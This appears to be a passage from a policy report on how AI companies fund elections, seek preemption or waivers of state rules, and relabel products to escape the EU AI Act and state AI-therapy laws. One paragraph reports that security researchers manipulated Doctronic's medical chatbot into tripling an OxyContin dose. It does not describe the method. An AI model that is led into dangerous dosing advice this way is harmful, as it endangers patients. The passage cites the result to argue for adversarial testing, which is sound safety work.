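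Leading the Future's win rate makes the super PAC look more effective than it was. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu reports that 25 of the 28 candidates the group had backed by then had won their primaries, but a super PAC can raise its success rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say*, reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI committees copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sledge found shortly before the November vote that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest such expenditure, $4.8 million, backed a Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate race.

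Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the money is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores may hesitate to sponsor an AI bill, even if the money did not decide the race. That effect would not appear in a count of wins and losses. But by October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

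Companies also spent at state level, where legislatures write most licensing law. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) report in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that Google, Meta and other technology interests provided at least 20% of contributions to outside groups active in California's legislative races. Uber was among the large donors. Critics called the spending an attempt to buy the legislature, and the industry replied that it was speaking up for itself as any interest group does. Anastasakos (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* that Meta put $65 million into the midterms but took back $25 million before the vote.

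Almost all of this is ordinary lobbying under the test. The spending concerned general AI laws and data centres, and OpenAI, Google and Meta would keep selling their main products whatever happened to those laws. Some of the money may have bought goodwill that helps in a later dispute over medical or legal advice, but that would be hard to prove.

### Few mobilised users

Uber's most effective political tactic was mobilizing its customers. ChatGPT has far more users than Uber had in 2015, and OpenAI could quickly show them a petition. There is little public evidence that it or any other chatbot company has tried this. OpenAI tells policymakers how many people ask ChatGPT about their health, but that is different from asking those people to write to a senator. Leading the Future's advertisements against Bores attacked his former job at the data company Palantir and did not ask voters to defend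 a chatbot.

One reason is probably that nobody has threatened to take ChatGPT away, whereas New Yorkers could imagine waiting 25 minutes for a car. AI is also unpopular. In a March poll that Rogelberg cites, 57% of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits, and respondents to another survey ranked it 29th in importance among 39 issues. A company that drew more attention to AI regulation might well lose the argument.

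Waymo is the clearest exception. In early 2026 it emailed people in Washington, DC, asking them to press city officials to allow its driverless service. Its position there resembled Uber's much more than OpenAI's does anywhere, because Waymo could not carry passengers without a driver until the city changed its rules. But it asked for help before launching, so officials could refuse without taking a service away from anyone.

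### Overriding state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It exempted general laws that treat AI like any comparable technology. A state could therefore probably have kept applying its ordinary medical licensing law to a chatbot company, but not a law that specifically bans AI therapy. California's self-driving permits would also have been at risk, since they apply only to cars that drive themselves. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, and an attempt to revive it in a defence bill failed that December.

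President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. Because an executive order cannot cancel a state law, he used it to put pressure on states. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome, and agencies to look for federal grants they could withhold from states with such laws. Trump also called for a bill to override state AI laws, except those on child safety or states' own use of AI.

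The order criticised one state law by name, Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. The next month Colorado's legislature replaced the act with a narrower one. Legislators had already postponed the act once and had been arguing over amendments since it passed, though the lawsuit may have hurried them. The act applied to regulated fields, since it covered AI used in decisions about loans, health care and legal services, but it dealt with discrimination in those decisions, not with who may practise medicine or law.

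Congress has since considered several bills. On 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that included overriding "cumbersome" state AI laws, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the effort to remove the 2025 moratorium, released a draft that would also override some state laws but keep some of the states' consumer-protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

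In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill that would ban state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* also quotes a clause that exempts state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model. A model advises patients after it is deployed, so state medical licensing laws would still apply.

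Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A press release on Capitol Releases says the sponsors spent seven weeks on feedback and narrowed the draft's override of state rules. The resulting FRONTIER Act would displace state rules in only three areas: developers' transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still regulate the people and companies that use AI, according to PolicyRisk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

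| Measure | What it would displace | Effect on sector rules |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | State laws regulating AI, for ten years | Ordinary licensing probably survives; AI therapy bans and perhaps self-driving permits do not |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing directly; it threatens lawsuits and loss of grants | None directly, but the government could sue over an AI-specific sector law |
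| House draft, June 2026 | State laws on developing models, for three years | Little, because it leaves laws on deployed products alone |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | State rules on developers' catastrophic-risk duties | Little or none |

Over about a year, the proposals that got furthest in the House moved away from sector rules. A separate Senate draft reported in September would combine an override with a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Of the bills, the SELF DRIVE Act most clearly targets a sector's safety rules. It would limit every state's self-driving rules, much as Texas overrode Austin's ride-hailing rules.

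The November elections gave Democrats control of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects them to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with a narrower override, and thinks members will fear the industry's committees less. Hashim made these predictions the morning after the vote, and the president would still have to sign the bill. In *AISN #85*, a newsletter from a group that works on AI risk, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) caution that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear.

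### The argument about a patchwork

Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks cross state lines. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so fifty sets of audits would mostly repeat each other. If two states demanded incompatible designs, the developer would have to build two versions or withdraw from one state.

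Opponents reply that Congress may remove state protections without adequately replacing them. The Daily Signal reports that critics of the June draft called states the first line of defence against chatbots that harm children. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's view that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The moratorium supports opponents' suspicion, since it would have suspended state laws for a decade without creating any federal safety duties.

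The argument against a patchwork of state rules is stronger for audits of a model than for professional licensing. Doctors and lawyers already need a licence in each state where they practise, so an AI company that objects to this is asking for an exemption its human competitors do not have. The company can answer that one good examination of a program should be enough because its copies are identical, unlike doctors. But states also have different rules on what a doctor may delegate or how quickly a tenant must answer an eviction notice, and the software has to get each state's rules right.

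### Waivers and the SANDBOX Act

A waiver suspends a rule for a named company instead of changing it for everyone. It differs from enforcement discretion because the company has to apply, and the regulator can attach conditions and an end date.

Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal system of waivers in September 2025. Under the SANDBOX Act, an AI company could ask the White House science office to suspend or modify a federal regulation that stands in its way. The application would have to describe the possible harm to health, safety and consumers and how the company would limit it. The agency responsible for the rule would normally have 90 days to respond, and the White House could treat silence as consent and overrule a refusal. Each waiver would last two years, with up to four renewals:

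2 years + (4 × 2 years) = 10 years

The bill's waivers could cover FDA device rules or federal vehicle standards but not state medical licensing. Supporters argue that agencies wrote many rules before modern AI existed and that a company with a safe product should not have to wait years for a revision. Consumer groups object that the public would bear the risks of the experiment. The bill's weakest feature is that it lets the White House overrule agencies, because FDA reviewers know more about a faulty heart monitor than White House staff do. A ten-year waiver would also outlast most AI products, so it would be nearly a permanent exemption for the company. The science office would recommend rules for Congress to repeal or amend, which creates an official route from a temporary waiver to a change in the law.

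### Utah and Doctronic

Utah already grants waivers through its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which a 2024 law created. The office can sign agreements that relax state rules for one company for a limited period, similar to what OpenAI proposed for health care in April. These agreements are separate from the sandbox for legal services that the state's supreme court runs.

The office's best-known agreement, which the state announced in January 2026, is with Doctronic, a startup whose software renews prescriptions. A patient confirms that she is in Utah, and the software retrieves her prescription history and asks about side effects and changes in her health. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers her to a human doctor. Doctronic charges about $4.

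The agreement covers roughly 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. It excludes opioid painkillers, injections and drugs for attention disorders, and the software cannot start a new treatment. Doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software can issue renewals in that class alone. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the software's decisions, so an injured patient would have someone to claim from. The CPUC had worried that injured Uber passengers would have no one to claim from.

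Doctronic meets the test for regulatory entrepreneurship because it could not lawfully sell automatic prescription renewals in Utah if the state enforced its usual rules. But it asked the state for permission first, and the state knew what the software would do before any patient used it.

The argument for the waiver is that people often run out of blood-pressure tablets because they cannot get an appointment, and missing doses can be more dangerous than a routine renewal. The American Medical Association warned that using AI without a doctor's input poses serious risks to patients. A patient may not mention a new symptom, such as swollen ankles, because she does not know it matters, but a doctor might notice it. In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that nobody had consulted the board beforehand.

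In March, security researchers at the firm Mindgard manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin. Their result shows why Utah should test the system in its pilot against people who lie to it as well as honest patients. The pilot excludes opioids and uses additional checks, so the result does not show that its renewals are unsafe.

Doctronic's main evidence of accuracy predates the pilot. The company reported that its software's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in all but four of 500 urgent-care cases (99.2%). Those cases were not renewals, and a match does not prove that either plan was right.

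The 250 checks are more relevant, but they can miss rare errors. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in every 500 renewals. The chance that doctors see no such mistake in the first 250 is

(1 − 1/500)²⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

A class of drugs could easily pass review even if about 1 in 500 of the software's renewals were dangerous. At that rate, about 200 patients would get a dangerous renewal if the software handled 100,000. Human doctors also make mistakes in renewals, so a fair assessment would compare the software's error rate with theirs, which the state would have to measure in the same way. Continuing to check a random sample of renewals would help the state find dangerous ones and make that comparison.

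Utah also cannot waive federal law. If the FDA decided that software that renews prescriptions by itself is a medical device, Doctronic would need the agency's permission as well, or at least a public statement that the agency would not enforce its requirements. The FDA's August discussion paper does not settle whether a product like this is a device.

A waiver can also become hard to end. By the time it expires, patients may rely on the service, and the office that granted it has a reputation at stake. Uber became too big to ban in a similar way, but here the state has agreed to the growth. One Utah precedent is moderately reassuring. After the AI office studied mental-health chatbots, the legislature passed a law in 2025 that gives their makers a defence against some claims of unlicensed practice. To use it, a company must document how it tests the chatbot and handles users at risk of harm.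 The protection is lasting, but it comes with duties that neither a disclaimer nor an expired waiver would have imposed.

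## Rules designed to resist reclassification, and their results by 2026

Companies often escape a sector's rules by changing a label, a contract or the person at the end of the process, while leaving the product mostly unchanged. Legislators have started to write rules meant to withstand such changes, but most were still too new to judge by the end of 2026. State laws against AI therapy have the clearest results so far. Some companies withdrew or renamed their specialised apps, while general chatbots carried on.

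### Three ways around the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams. These duties include managing risks, keeping technical documentation and providing for human oversight. Estimates of the cost go as high as €400,000 for some systems. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how companies might reduce that burden through avoision. It considers only moves that would keep to the letter of the Act, defeat its purpose and save money, and sorts them into three tiers.

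A company can try to leave the Act's scope. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy. A lender might therefore have an employee review its credit model's output, and argue that the software only gives advice, which the employee can ignore. Yew and colleagues see "a valid question" about whether such software is still an AI system. They consider this arrangement harmful because people tend to accept AI advice, so a nominal reviewer passes on its errors. The legal argument looks weak, since the Act's definition explicitly includes software that produces recommendations.

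A company can also claim the Act's exemption for systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A firm could run a commercially useful project under a research label, publish little, and later use the data or models in its products. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan's whalers, who killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for science.

The third tier is a move to a lighter category. Software for marking students' work is classed as high-risk, while general-purpose models are subject to fewer rules. A developer could therefore present its marking software as a general-purpose model that is useful in schools, without changing the software or the marks it gives.

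All of this is hypothetical. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the Act, most of which did not yet apply, and relied on analogies with other fields. They note that companies already sell general-purpose models to schools, but a company may do that just because schools want them. They accept that courts could reject some of the moves and that loopholes sometimes lead to useful inventions. Their taxonomy is more useful for testing a draft law than for judging what companies have done.

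### What each design does to the gamble

In the simple model of early entry, a company launches without approval when its profit during the wait (G × d) plus the compliance costs it avoids (C) exceeds its expected loss from enforcement (q × F). Legislators can influence any of these terms.

| Design | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Trigger based on actual function or foreseeable use | Raises q, because a new label no longer wins the case |
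| Presumption against the company | Raises q, because doubt counts against the company |
| Register of claimed exemptions | Keeps q high, because the regulator can act before the product has many users |
| Ban on claiming a licensed title | Raises F, but only for companies that use certain words |
| Ban on an activity | Removes approval as an option, so only q × F holds a company back |
| Liability for harm | Raises F in line with the injuries, whether or not a regulator acts |
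| Regulatory sandbox | Lowers d and C, so waiting costs less |

### Foreseeable use

The AI Act's ban on certain sexual images is the purest example of a rule triggered by foreseeable use. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited companies from selling AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems that developers intend for this purpose. It also covers any system whose design makes such output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the developer has adequate safeguards, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer therefore cannot avoid the ban by calling its product a general art tool, and needs filters that work, including against foreseeable misuse.

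This design would be harder to apply to medicine or law. Almost nobody loses anything of value when an image generator refuses to undress a stranger, but blocking every foreseeable medical recommendation from a chatbot would also leave people who have no doctor to ask without that advice.

The Act's high-risk rules instead start from a system's intended purpose, as device law does. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret that purpose broadly. If a developer presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help if the company's examples or advertising promote it. This addresses the third tier of the taxonomy.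 It would also be a problem for OpenAI. The company's terms prohibit tailored medical advice without a professional's involvement, but its publicity describes a patient whom ChatGPT warned about a possible stroke.

The guidelines are a draft from May 2026 and would not bind the courts even in final form. A developer could also get around them by removing the promotional examples and repeating the same limits in all its materials, without changing the model. People who know that the chatbot answers health questions would keep asking them. The Commission's reading burdens developers that write no exclusions. Their chatbots could count as high-risk because someone might use them to mark exams, even if most customers use them to write emails. Many developers would probably respond by adding exclusions.

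### The AI Act's exemptions and register

Article 6 of the Act classifies an AI system as high-risk in two situations. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. The second is when the developer intends the system for a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or credit.

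A developer whose system is on the list can still declare it not to be high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas sets out four conditions, any one of which is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

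Software that copies job applications into a table could meet the first condition, but software that ranks the applicants could not use the exemption, because it profiles people and the Act never exempts profiling.

The exemption is easy to claim because a company has to prove only one of four points, as under the Czech draft on platform work. Here the developer is also the first to decide whether it qualifies, since Freshfields, another law firm, describes the exemption as a filter that companies apply by self-declaration.

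The Commission's draft would narrow the exemption considerably. According to Cuatrecasas, a system would lose the exemption if it were part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision about someone. A company therefore could not split a hiring tool into four "preparatory" programs and exempt each one. Hogan Lovells explains that human oversight alone would not preserve the exemption either, because a reviewer does not change what the system is for. The draft addresses nominal human review better than the FDA's test does.

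A company that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty to save companies money. Parliament and the member states restored it, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but simplifies the form. It deletes two items, including the developer's short summary of why its system is not high-risk. The public will therefore see which condition a company relies on but not its reasoning, which national authorities can still request.

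Even a short entry in a register could change whether a company chooses to enter the market early. In the earlier example, entering early was worthwhile for a firm that had 500,000 users by the time the regulator decided, but not for one that had none. A register can make the regulator decide sooner, provided someone there reads the entries. It costs companies little and takes no product away from anyone. Its main weakness is that it records only companies that admit to being on the list, so a developer that says its chatbot has nothing to do with hiring has no exemption to claim and nothing to register.

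The high-risk rules have no results yet because the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products. The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component in two ways. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one, which gives manufacturers a reason to describe their software that way. But AI whose failure would endanger health or safety counts, whatever its maker calls it. For instance, software that a lift maker sells to save energy is still a safety component if a fault in it could injure a passenger.

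### California's ban on medical titles

California has long prohibited unlicensed people from calling themselves doctors, dentists or nurses. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends those prohibitions to companies that develop or deploy AI. It applies to both a product's advertising and what the software does, so a chatbot that introduces itself as a physician breaks the law even if the company's website never uses the word. The Act also prohibits wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. The board that licenses the profession can seek an injunction. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so a developer may break the law again in every conversation where its chatbot calls itself a doctor.

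This rule is easy to apply and hard to evade, because the board needs only a transcript and a list of licence holders. It also requires very little of a company, which can comply by deleting a few words and still give the same medical advice. The California Assembly's analysis recorded no opposition to the bill, which had passed an earlier committee by 17 votes to none.

The law's reputation is broader than its text. The law firm Hooper Lundy describes it as prohibiting AI from functioning as a licensed health professional. The firm also reports that Mia Bonta, the bill's author, responded to ChatGPT Health and a similar Anthropic product by calling for more scrutiny and stressing compliance with the new rules. But a chatbot that says "I am an AI" and then recommends a dose uses no prohibited title. There is little public evidence so far of how the boards are using their new power.

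Honest labels may not stop people from relying on the advice either. Krook cites an experiment in which some people still believed a chatbot was human after researchers told them it was a chatbot. A title ban prevents one kind of deception, but patients can be harmed without being deceived.

Similar provisions are spreading through state laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states have passed such laws, which commonly ban misrepresenting licensed services. Most of these laws cover only chatbots with human-like traits, so a developer of a plainer assistant may fall outside them. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are also trying to write the safety rules so that they exempt some key products. If a law's definitions exempt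 a product, the company doesn't need to relabel it to avoid the rules. Companies have had many chances to seek such exemptions, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in the states this year.

### Seven state laws on AI therapy

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but these states' laws differ more than the word "ban" suggests.

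| State | What the law prohibits | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | AI that claims to be a therapist or doctor, or that is "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care | In force July 2025 |
| Illinois | Offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it; clinicians letting AI make therapeutic decisions | In force August 2025 |
| Tennessee | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | In force July 2026 |
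| Maine | Offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it | In force July 2026 |
| Colorado | AI that acts as, or passes for, a licensed professional; clinicians must also disclose their use of AI | Enacted June 2026 |
| Vermont | Offering mental health services unless a professional provides them or they are part of an approved study | Enacted June 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Much the same as Illinois | Enacted June 2026 |

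Tennessee's law is really a title ban. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey by an app company, counts six states. It leaves out Colorado and Maine and adds Utah, which allows the chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. Moen says Rhode Island's law took effect in June, while *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives January 2027. The differences matter to a company that sells in every state, because a chatbot can satisfy Utah's rules and still count as an illegal therapist in Illinois (Quartz, 2026).

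Illinois has the most informative record. The stated purpose of the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is to protect consumers from "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reports that Ash, which its makers called the first AI designed for therapy, stopped letting people in Illinois create a profile. Meditation apps such as Calm were unaffected because the law does not cover general wellness.

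Another app, Earkick, had changed the description on its website from "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care" by late September 2025, The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025) reports. Earkick's chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, said that "we're not diagnosing". WHOOP similarly dropped the phrase "medical-grade". If Earkick's conversations stayed the same, the law changed what customers expect of the app but not what it does for them. That change has some value, since people in distress may rely more on an app described as a counsellor.

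Ash also asked its users to lobby, which the larger chatbot companies have mostly avoided. In a message to people in Illinois, it complained that "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash and left the unregulated chatbots free to cause harm, according to Fortune (2025). Ash had an interest in saying so, but the complaint is a fair reading of the law. The ban applies to anyone who offers therapy, so it clearly covers a company that advertises "therapy," while a company that sells a general assistant can say it doesn't offer therapy.

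Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, also points to this gap in IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*. She says that some apps' withdrawal shows the law is having an effect, but that patients can still turn to tools like ChatGPT for conversations that resemble therapy. Nevada's wording has the same gap, because a general-purpose model isn't "specifically programmed" for mental health care. If OpenAI trained its model to respond better to people in crisis, Nevada could argue that the model now fit that description, so the law might discourage useful safety work.

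Gerke also doubts that the maximum fine of $10,000 in Illinois will deter large companies. At the hypothetical profit of $2 million a month, a company would earn $36 million from 18 months of illegal sales, which equals 3,600 maximum fines. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether Illinois counts each user, each conversation or each advertisement as a separate violation. The same question remains open for the maximum fines Moen lists in Nevada ($15,000) and Tennessee ($5,000).

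Nobody seems to have measured what happened to the people who lost access to Ash. Some may have found a therapist, switched to ChatGPT, or gone without help. Whether switching to ChatGPT left people worse off depends on whether a specialised app handles a crisis better. The laws also restrict care that a professional supervises. An Illinois therapist may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, even between sessions. Vermont is more flexible and, according to Digital Health Insights, lets professionals use AI tools that protect patients' privacy if they first review and approve the services. Vermont also makes an exception for approved studies, so developers can lawfully test whether their product works.

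### Liability for the advice itself

New York legislators have proposed a rule that would apply to a chatbot's answers regardless of how its maker describes the product. As introduced, Senate Bill 7263 would prohibit a company from letting its chatbot give substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The bill covers law, medicine and several other professions. Users could sue for their losses, and a company could not escape liability merely by telling them they were talking to an AI.

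This wording covers more than impersonation, although people often describe the bill as a measure against it. Under the bill, Graciela Dela Torre could argue that ChatGPT gave her individual advice that only a lawyer may give, whether or not it claimed to be a lawyer. The bill would also defeat OpenAI's argument that software is not a person, because it treats ChatGPT's answer as if a person had given it.

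The bill moves the classification problem from the product to each answer, because a court would still have to decide where information ends and advice begins. Developers that cannot predict the result may block whole subjects, and the tenant with an eviction notice would lose help that might have been correct. Limiting claims to actual losses reduces this danger somewhat. The bill also excludes developers that only license their technology to the company running the chatbot. Yew and colleagues call this kind of arrangement "finger-pointing". A large developer could supply the model and leave the liability with a small operator that has no money to pay.

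The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to ignoring classification. It is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and lets people injured by a defect claim compensation without proving that the company was careless. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. The directive also contains presumptions. For example, if a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. This is the nearest thing in AI law to the presumptions that California and the EU adopted for platform workers. National governments have to write the liability directive into their own law, and most missed the deadline for doing so with the platform directive.

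Even here a developer can contest a definition, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the CJEU considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's answers are information too. An injured user could reply that the software composed the answer for her alone, and no court has settled the question.

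Liability is the only one of these designs that brings some of the harm to other people into F, through damages. But damages are paid years later, and only to people who know that bad advice injured them and can prove it.

### Sandboxes and supervised tests

A sandbox reduces the gain from skipping the regulatory process. In the earlier example, early entry paid whenever the chance of enforcement was below 46%. If a sandbox cut the wait from 18 months to six and halved the $10 million compliance cost, a developer that skipped the process would gain only $17 million ($12 million from avoiding the wait and $5 million from avoiding compliance costs), and the threshold would fall to 17%.

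Under the AI Act, at least one national sandbox must be running by August 2027, a year after the original deadline. A&O Shearman says that the EU may set up its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies, and that data protection authorities must take part when a project uses personal data. The 2026 amendments let more developers test high-risk products in real conditions outside a sandbox. Utah's waivers are further along, but they have produced little evidence yet about patients.

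In a sandbox, the public gets data and an end date in return for relaxed rules. Without them, a sandbox is just an exemption. If a company must report every error and stop after a year unless the results are good, the regulator learns things it could not have learned from an application, but participants bear some of the risk of the experiment. A sandbox also attracts only companies that believe they need permission. By joining, a developer that already sells its chatbot as an information service would be volunteering for supervision it has so far avoided.

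### One dose suggestion under every rule

Elena, an invented patient, takes 75 micrograms of levothyroxine a day for an underactive thyroid. She uploads a blood test to a general chatbot, which suggests 100 micrograms because one hormone is high. A higher dose is often the right response to such a result. But if Elena has been forgetting her tablets, 100 micrograms may be too much once she takes them regularly, and too much can disturb the heart's rhythm.

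Suppose the developer first advertises this feature as a way to adjust medication. It then renames the feature "health insights", adds a disclaimer and ends each answer with advice to see a doctor, but doesn't change the suggestion.

| Rule | Before the relabelling | After it |
|---|---|---|
| American device law | Covers the feature, because the advertising shows a medical purpose | Uncertain; the FDA can look past a disclaimer but may choose not to |
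| AI Act, as the Commission's draft reads it | High-risk if EU device law also requires an outside assessment | A disclaimer alone fails; consistent limits in all materials might succeed |
| AI Act register of exemptions | Does not apply, because advising patients on doses is not a listed use | Does not apply |
| California's AB 489 | Applies only if the chatbot uses a title such as "doctor" | Does not apply once the title is gone |
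| State therapy laws | Do not apply to thyroid treatment | Do not apply |
| New York's bill | Probably applies, since a person would need a licence to change the dose | Probably still applies |
| EU product liability | Applies if the dose injures Elena and the answer counts as part of the software | Much the same |
| Sandbox | Applies only if the company asks to join | The company has less reason to ask |
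| A ban worded like the one on intimate images | Would apply unless safeguards reliably prevent such suggestions | No change |

Under the AI Act, the Commission can decide how to read "intended purpose" in its own guidelines, but Elena's chatbot is high-risk only if the separate medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. That law has its own definition of purpose, which relies heavily on what the maker says, so a company that escapes device law also escapes this part of the AI Act.

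If the drug were an antidepressant, the therapy laws might apply. Vermont's law covers "mental health services", which could plausibly include advice on psychiatric drugs. Illinois would have to argue that changing a dose is therapy, which is a harder case to make. In both states the company would reply that it offers a general assistant.

Sending each suggestion to a doctor before Elena sees it would work better for the developer than a new name. In the United States, the software's suggestions would then go to a professional, so it could qualify for the decision-support exemption if it shows its reasons. The New York bill would probably not apply either, because a licensed person would be giving the advice. Vermont explicitly allows this arrangement. If the doctor reads Elena's history and asks about missed tablets, Elena is safer and the lighter rules make sense. But the American exemption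 could still apply if the doctor spent only ten seconds on each case, approving 360 suggestions an hour.
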